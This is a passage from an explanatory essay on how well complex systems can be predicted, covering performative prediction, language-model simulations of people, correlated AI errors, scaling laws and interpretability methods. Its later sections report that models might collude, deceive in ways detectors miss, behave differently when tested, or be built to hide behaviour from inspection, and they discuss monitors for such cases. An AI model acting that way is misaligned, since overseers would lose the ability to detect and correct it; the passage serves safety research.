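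If drivers react three times as strongly, each forecast minute removes 1.5 minutes of delay. A forecast of 12 minutes would still come true, but if an app starts with a forecast of 10 and then always forecasts the latest delay, the delays will be 15, 7.5 and 18.75 minutes, and the swings will keep growing. If the app instead moved its forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest delay each time, it would settle at 12. More generally, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of step-by-step learning algorithms converge to stability.

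In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can come true despite people's reactions to it, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that influence events and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

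Publishing an accurate forecast of this kind may still be a bad idea. If depositors trust a forecaster, she may be right whether she predicts that a bank will survive or that it will fail, because either forecast brings about the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model finds patterns, from steering, in which it moves people towards outcomes that it predicts more accurately. A company with enough influence over its users can improve its predictions by steering them.

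*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be the worst available. In a simple example, a model has one setting θ and a loss of θ²/2 − zθ, and the data shift to z = 0.8θ when people use the model. Each retraining sets θ to the current z, so θ shrinks by a fifth every time and approaches 0. But once the model's effect on the data is included, its loss is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 0, the value that retraining approaches.

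### People simulated by language models

Centaur, the model from the previous section, learned from millions of choices in psychology experiments. Other researchers ask general-purpose language models to answer as particular people would. Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for two hours each for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments, then repeated them two weeks later. In a revised version of the study, the group gave Claude Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

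| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| Whole interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

This is one of the clearest examples in the social sciences of a sequence of increasingly accurate approximations. Each step adds accuracy, and none requires simulating anyone's brain. The returns diminish quickly, since a random fifth of the interview supplied about three-quarters of the accuracy gained from the full interview.

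The results look less impressive compared with the first row of the table. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats an earlier finding from these interviews, that simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In the revised study, the best simulation without extra training reaches 92% on this measure, but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75%.

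Extra detail didn't always help. In the economic games, which involved real money, simulations based on interviews and surveys did no better than those based on demographic facts, and about as well as guessing the average choice. The simulated people stayed closer to the choice that would earn them the most than the real people did.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, which compared people with their "digital twins" in 19 new studies. A digital twin is a language model given a person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, no better than those of simulations given only demographic facts. Their correlation with people's answers was only about 0.2, although the personal details did improve it. The two projects used different questions and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable,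 but both projects suggest that rich detail helps most with attitudes close to those a person has already described.

Simulated groups do better at predicting which effects will be larger. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the correlation was at least as high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the correlation was 0.92 for simulations with interviews and surveys, but those simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. A researcher could use such simulations to guess which of several messages will persuade people most, but shouldn't rely on them to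 estimate the size of the effect.

Simulated averages can also be quite inaccurate. Even with interviews and surveys, the simulations' average answer to a question typically missed the real average by 0.16 standard deviations. A random sample of about 25 real people would be as accurate. Averaging over 1,052 simulated people doesn't remove the error, because one language model produced all of them and it tends to make the same mistake about many people. When the model had only demographic facts about a person, its answers matched the real person's only 61% of the time, but matched those of a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, its answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and the no-information simulation's 64% of the time.

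The evidence only partly supports the idea that groups are easier to predict than individuals. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, as in the study of lifespans, but not errors that a model makes about everyone.

### Institutions that use AI

Banks, courts and government departments may come to share this weakness as they hand decisions to AI systems, because many of them will use the same few models. Suppose that 1,000 lenders each estimate next year's house prices with a typical error of σ, and any two lenders' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

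σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/1,000).

| Correlation between lenders' errors | Typical error of the average if σ is 10% | Equivalent number of independent lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 91 |
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 4 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

A small correlation between lenders removes most of the benefit of having many of them, including for the people they assess. If each lender wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants and the errors are independent, three lenders in a row will reject only one good applicant in a thousand. If all three use the same model and see the same application, they will all reject the same one in ten.

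Using models from different companies only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Human experts make shared mistakes too, as the record on recessions shows, so the correlation between AI systems' errors should be compared with that of the people they replace. Nobody has made this comparison for most institutions.

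Institutions that use copies of one AI system can also be easier to model. A regulator can't make a thousand loan officers relive last year's crisis, but she can run one copy of their AI system through it many times and learn something about the other copies. She can also test a new version before anyone uses it. In some cases, this would make token prediction easier than it is with people. These tests work less well if the copies have different instructions and records, or influence one another in ways the tests omit.

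The speed of change is a separate problem. Economists have learned about recessions from decades of data on people whose habits change slowly, whereas companies may replace an AI model within months. Suppose that a monthly measurement of some behaviour has random noise of 10 units, and the behaviour drifts by 0.1 units a month. If a forecaster estimates its present value with a plain average, she does best using about the last 27 months, with a typical error of about 2.4 units. If the drift is ten times faster, older data become outdated sooner, so she does best using only the last six months, and her typical error rises to about 5.1 units.

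In this example, the forecasts get worse but still have some use. When the drift is ten times faster, the errors are a little over twice as large, which might be tolerable, and more frequent measurements would reduce them. But a new AI model might change its behaviour suddenly, and a rare event such as a bank run may never happen during the life of any one model. The forecaster would then have no real data on how current systems behave in a run and would have to rely on simulations.

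*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough survey of what can go wrong among many AI systems. It describes three kinds of failure: systems with the same goal may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems that should compete may collude. It also lists seven factors that make failures more likely, such as network effects, through which similar systems can fail in the same way at once, and feedback that destabilises a market. The survey draws on game theory and many small experiments and past incidents. It gives researchers good hypotheses to test, much like Hayek's predictions of patterns, but no model that estimates how often a particular failure will occur or how much damage it will do.

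*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI systems gradually took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. These institutions could also weaken one another. For example, companies that no longer needed many workers could use their wealth to influence the state.

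Their argument resembles Lucas's. A political scientist could see in past data that rich countries usually look after their citizens, and predict that much richer countries will do so even better. But if that relation existed because governments needed their citizens' work, it could disappear once governments no longer needed it, just as the link between inflation and unemployment disappeared once expectations changed. Data from before AI would be little help in predicting this, since governments needed workers throughout that period. States that live on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens are a partial precedent, though researchers disagree about how much oil itself affects how they govern.

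Kulveit and colleagues present this as a chain of plausible mechanisms, without equations for how fast it would happen or what would stop it. They recommend measuring how much economic, cultural and political influence passes from people to AI systems. These measurements would supply the macro-variables for a model of the process, but researchers would still have to discover the rules for how they change.

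## How well artificial neural networks have been approximated

Researchers who study brains or economies can often blame a poor model on missing data, but those who study artificial neural networks can't. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that whoever runs the network can see its neurons, its connections and which neurons become active when it answers a question. They can also run the same input a thousand times, changing a different number in the network each time. If they still can't find a good approximation, the cause is their methods or the network itself.

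The microprocessor that standard neuroscience methods failed to explain was as open to inspection as a neural network, but engineers had designed its levels. Nobody plans a network's inner structure, which training produces by gradually adjusting the weights. Studying networks can therefore show whether useful levels appear in a complex system when nobody designs them.

A full copy of the network is trivially accurate, so the task is to find a description that is much smaller or that holds for inputs nobody has tried.

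### Predicting the average

The coarsest useful description of a language model is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss for each token (a word or part of a word) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

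Scaling laws predict this average from a few quantities, such as the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a loss of 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. The constant 1.69 is the formula's estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became.

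These laws can hold for training runs far larger than the ones they were fitted to. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. Two or three macro-variables therefore predict the loss very well, even though they leave out the individual weights.

Developers and regulators usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined earlier results on 46 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. In only 18 tasks (39%) did scores follow the usual hoped-for simple curve as loss fell. In the other 28, as models improved, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too erratically to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

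Small changes in method also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text and found that, for one task, which collection looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss. On a test of common sense, scores followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

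The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, so it isn't a general success rate for such forecasts. One apparent failure arose because the models in one study covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend that the other study found. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make the forecasts more reliable. But their results show that a model's abilities aren't always as predictable as its loss.

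### How a smooth average hides sudden changes

A score can jump even if everything it depends on improves gradually. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right, and its errors on different steps are independent.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

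A researcher who records only how many problems a model solves sees almost no improvement until the model gets about 80% of steps right, and then a steep rise. She could have predicted the rise if she had recorded a finer macro-variable, the share of individual steps the model gets right.

In other cases, the sudden change is real. Suppose that models learn 1,000 separate skills as they grow, each all at once but at a different model size, and that each skill lowers the average loss by 0.001. The loss would fall by a total of 1, and the fall would look smooth on a chart. Researchers could use the curve to predict the average loss very well, but not to predict which skill comes next. Lourie and colleagues note that using a different measure of success removes some of the observed jumps but not others.

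Scaling laws therefore provide only limited evidence that a model is safe. They hold whether or not a model has dangerous abilities, so a developer who has predicted the loss correctly still has to test for those abilities.

### Rewriting activity as a few active features

Many researchers have looked for a more informative level inside the network. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a network's parts to work out what procedures it has learned. Single neurons turned out to be poor units for this, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

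A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, there are 768 of them per token. The autoencoder has a dictionary of features, each of which is a direction in this space of 768 numbers, and it works in three steps:

1. It computes from the activations how strongly each feature is present.
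2. It sets most of these strengths to zero. In one common design, it keeps only the k strongest.
3. It multiplies each remaining feature by its strength and adds them up, which gives an approximate copy of the original activations.

Training adjusts the dictionary until the copies are as close as possible to the originals. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name what it stands for, such as the city of Paris or a line of computer code.

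Researchers measure the error in two ways. One is reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The other is to replace the original activations with the copy and measure how much worse the network predicts text. The second test matters because even a small reconstruction error may affect something the network relies on.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The last column of this table compares the damage from using an autoencoder's copy of the layer with the damage from setting the layer to zero. A score of 100% would mean the copy did no damage.

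| Features in dictionary | Average number active | Reconstruction error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Each larger dictionary gives a better copy, so this looks like a graded sequence of approximations, though the gains shrink. The first doubling, from 768 features to 1,536, cut the error by 0.50, and the last cut it by 0.07. The largest dictionary also has more numbers in it (about 151 million) than GPT-2 small has parameters (124 million), so the description as a whole is no smaller than the network. It does make each state easier for a person to read, because few features are active at once.

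The high percentages in the last column also make the copies look better than they are, because they are measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which does enormous damage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on this measure, but with the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing. Both figures measure the same error. If a model's loss is 2 normally and 12 with the layer set to zero, a score of 98.2% means a loss of 2.18, and scaling laws show that lowering a loss by even 0.1 takes a lot of computing.

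### The error that remains

Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error follows a scaling law of its own. For a dictionary of n features with k active at a time, they fitted

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n, so it sets a floor. The error here is a share of what one would get by always guessing the average activations. With 128 active features, the formula gives these values:

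| Features in dictionary | Error according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 34% |
| 17 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| no limit | 18% |

The floor can't be a strict limit on every possible dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large one could reproduce any activations perfectly with a single active feature, because it would have a feature for every direction. Such a dictionary would be as useless as the summary in the first section that maps every state to itself. The floor is an estimate for the kind of dictionary people can train, extrapolated from the sizes they have tried.

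Gao and colleagues fitted the scaling law at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through a model from the GPT-4 series. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) therefore investigates how the scaling law varies between layers, and links the differences to the geometry of the activations. Larger networks are also harder to approximate. Gao and colleagues found that with the same number of active features, a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and that its error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

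Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, the part of the activations that the dictionaries leave out. They found that it is not just random noise. Weighted sums of the original activations predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's size for nearly every autoencoder, and between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error itself. Large dictionaries mostly had large errors on the same passages of text as small ones, much as every team in the Fragile Families contest did badly on the same families.

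The predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, so it probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active features was the same. In some other layers it shrank a little, so the result may not hold throughout a network. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part separately, and the one for the unpredictable part gave worse copies and features that were harder to explain. A better method of choosing which features to activate hardly reduced the unpredictable part. They conclude that larger dictionaries may not be the best way to explain more of what a network does.

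When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the copy, the network's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Both parts therefore affect what the network does, and neither can be dropped harmlessly like the detail that renormalization removes from a magnet.

Related experiments bear on whether networks correct small errors, as digital gates do. Wes Gurnee found that an autoencoder's errors damage a network's predictions more than random errors of the same size. In later experiments, which Engels and colleagues also describe, the autoencoder's errors did no more damage than changes that moved the activations towards those for some other text. So networks seem to tolerate random noise better than changes towards a different meaning.

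### No single correct dictionary

Leask and colleagues found that their dictionaries of a network's features were neither complete nor made of parts that can't be divided further. They call a set of features canonical if it has both of these properties and is also unique, but they tested only the first two. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features.

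To test completeness, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some features made the smaller dictionary's copies worse because they repeated what it already contained. Others improved the copies, so they must have carried information it lacked. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", with no similar feature in the dictionary of 768. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

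To test whether features can be divided, researchers trained another autoencoder on the features themselves. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. It represented 49,152 features using 2,304 parts, about four per feature, and accounted for 55% of the variation among the features. Given only a description of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

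The preference for few active features helps to explain this. Suppose a network processes pictures of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. Six features are enough to describe them, three for shape and three for colour, but every picture then activates two features. In a dictionary of nine features, one for each combination of shape and colour, every picture activates only one. Training that rewards sparse descriptions therefore favours the combined features, even though they add no information.

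The comparison with pi fits these dictionaries fairly well, since no size is the correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes for each task. But fractions can get arbitrarily close to pi, whereas the error of these dictionaries seems to level off as they grow. The levels also don't nest neatly, since some features in a large dictionary combine several from a smaller one instead of dividing one of them.

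Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, neither large, and they leave open whether another method would find a canonical set. Even without one, good levels of abstraction may still exist. Economists, for example, find it useful to divide an economy into industries without believing that there is only one correct list.

### From features to circuits

A dictionary supplies macro-variables that describe a network's state at one layer, but not the rules for how one state leads to the next. To find those rules, researchers have to work out how features at one layer affect features at later ones.

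In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the best-known attempt, researchers at Anthropic replaced part of a language model with a more readable substitute. An ordinary model alternates between layers that move information between tokens and layers that process each token separately. The substitute imitates the layers that process tokens separately, using sparse features that can each affect several later layers. For a given piece of text, the method holds fixed which tokens draw on which others. The effects of features on one another then simply add up, so researchers can draw a graph showing how much each feature contributed to the next word.

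One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which help produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because they used the graph to correctly predict the result of an intervention.

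The results are weaker in general. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the work, reports that the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Small errors in one layer feed into the next, as in the chains of theories that worried Shah. For a single graph, the researchers add the missing amounts back so that the final answer comes out right, but these corrections are unexplained. They said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had captured only a small part of the mechanism.

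A graph also covers only one prompt. It can't predict what the model will do with another prompt until somebody shows that the same features interact in the same way there. The method also takes as given which tokens draw information from which others, so it doesn't explain how the model determines this.

### When a network counts as running an algorithm

In circuit tracing, researchers start with the network and look for an explanation. They can also start with a proposed algorithm and test whether the network runs it. The leading method for this is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed from earlier work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

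An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's so that interventions on the two have matching results. If a researcher changes something inside the network, runs it and maps the result to a state of the algorithm, they must get the same answer as if they had made the corresponding change in the algorithm and run that. This extends the commuting condition from the first section to cover interventions as well as the system's ordinary behaviour.

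One test case is a task with four items, split into two pairs. The answer is yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the two results. The table shows what the algorithm predicts if someone replaces one intermediate result in a run with the corresponding result from another run.

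| Run | Items | Left pair matches | Right pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | A A, B C | yes | no | no |
| Second run | D E, F F | no | yes | no |
| First run, with the left result from the second | A A, B C | no | no | yes |

Suppose a researcher thinks that eight of the numbers inside the network hold the result for the left pair. She copies those numbers from the second run into the first. If she is right, the network should now answer yes, even though it answered no in both original runs. She repeats this with many pairs of runs and records how often the network gives the predicted answer.

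The eight numbers can be combinations of neurons' activations as well as the activations of eight individual neurons. A reversible map produces these combinations by rewriting all of a layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues used linear maps, which in effect rotate the space of activations, but the definition also allows far more complicated maps.

### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

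In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a limit on the map, and under a few conditions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, so passing the test shows very little. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that for any required answer each layer has a state that could produce it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps. They think real networks usually come close to meeting these conditions.

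The reason is that a sufficiently complicated map can do the computation itself. If a layer's activations identify the input, the map can compute from them whether the left pair matches, even if the network never does. After the transplant, it can set the activations to whatever makes the network give the predicted answer. Similarly, someone with a long enough codebook could find the rules of chess in a telephone directory, but only because the codebook contained them.

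Experiments have found such maps in practice. On the four-item task, the most complicated map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues then tested language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to". The proposed algorithm records which of the two people is the giver and then names the other. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched small trained models that can't do the task, though less well.

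Claiming that a network contains a certain level of abstraction therefore means little without a limit on how complex the map between the network and that level can be. Allowing only linear maps would remove the problem, but some networks appear to store information in ways that no linear map can separate. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

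The result is less damaging to research that keeps the map simple. In the 410-million-parameter model, a map with eight layers worked throughout training, and even before training began. Maps with one or two layers worked only later, and linear maps came close only once training had finished. The simplest map that works therefore reflects what the network has learned. A sensible rule, in the spirit of Dennett's test for real patterns, would be to count the map's length as part of the description, so that a fit that needs an enormous map counts for little.

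### Whether to start from the top or the bottom

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that these difficulties were to be expected. They see large networks as complex systems, which scientists usually study through high-level patterns, as meteorologists study weather without tracing molecules. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can hold perhaps a paragraph of explanation in mind. They say that if a paragraph could capture what the weights do, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

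An AI Frontiers article reviews attempts to explain how neural networks work. One method highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly matter most to a network's decision, but its results barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, but the explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and in March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority.

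They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. A researcher might record a network's activations as it produces honest statements and then dishonest ones, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. She can use the resulting direction to detect dishonesty, or add it to the activations to make the network more honest, without knowing which circuits are involved.

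The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Both accept that useful levels exist above single neurons. Mechanistic researchers already work with features spread over many neurons, and a direction for honesty is also a pattern across many neurons. The camps disagree about how far down an explanation has to reach.

Mechanistic researchers can also answer the argument about length. A network may need terabytes to store everything it knows, but one of its behaviours can still have a short explanation, as in the Dallas example. Hendrycks and Hiscott's best point is that short explanations leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But this objection applies at least as much to their own approach, because a single direction for honesty leaves out far more than a circuit does, and a network might deceive people in some unusual way that the direction doesn't detect.

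The dispute matters for safety because showing that a model has no harmful mechanism requires different evidence from showing that it has one. Someone who finds a circuit that makes a model lie has shown that the model is unsafe, even if she understands nothing else about it. To rule out such a circuit by examining the network's internals, she would have to account for nearly everything the network does. Nobody can do this for a large model at present, because a fifth of the variation in activations is unexplained and only a quarter of prompts yield satisfying graphs. Optimists reply that the tools are young. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

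If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, safety claims will have to rest on tests of behaviour and on high-level measurements, which can be very good at finding common problems but are weaker on rare ones. If a model passes a million independent tests without a harmful answer, the true rate could still be about three in a million at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model that answers a billion similar questions would give about 3,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that fails if the model behaves differently when tested.

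Neel Nanda, who worked on the study of canonical features, leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025, the team said it had turned from the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks to a more pragmatic approach. It now prefers to start with a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might work, and measure progress on a task with a known answer. For example, researchers can train a model to withhold a piece of information and then test which methods reveal it.

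This approach doesn't require finding a correct dictionary, because a method only has to beat the alternatives at a particular job. It therefore supports only modest safety claims. It might show that a detector catches 95% of the lies in a set of tests, which would be useful to a developer who combines the detector with other safeguards, but not that it will catch a kind of lie that nobody thought to include.

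### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, has questioned whether people need to understand the explanation. It is looking for "heuristic explanations", which a computer could derive from a network's weights and use to estimate how the network behaves. An explanation could then be as long as the network, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about what fits into a person's mind wouldn't apply.

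A heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Suppose that a network gives a harmful answer only when two neurons are active together, and that each is active for one input in 1,000. If they are independent, this will happen for one input in a million. But suppose the weights show that both neurons receive a strong signal from the same earlier neuron, so that when one is active, the other is active half the time. The estimate then rises to one in 2,000. If the first estimate were right, random testing would need about a million inputs to find one harmful answer, whereas the calculation uses the weights directly.

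Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, because the computer may have missed a connection. But a proof about a large network may be impossibly long, and estimates that improve as the computer accounts for more connections would themselves form a series of increasingly accurate approximations.

The Center also hopes to use these explanations to detect unusual behaviour. Suppose a model reports each night that a warehouse is secure. On ordinary nights, the explanation for this report is that the model received camera images of an undisturbed room. If the model gives the same report one night but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it, a monitor could raise an alarm, even if nobody understood what had changed inside the model.

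If this worked, researchers could support safety claims by estimating how often a model will do something too rare to have appeared in any test. So far it is mainly a research programme, with experiments on small networks. No efficient method of inspection can succeed for every network, because people can use ideas related to pseudorandom functions to build networks that hide some of their behaviour. The Center's researchers have therefore considered building the explanation while the network trains, when each change to the weights is small and the computer can record the reason for it.
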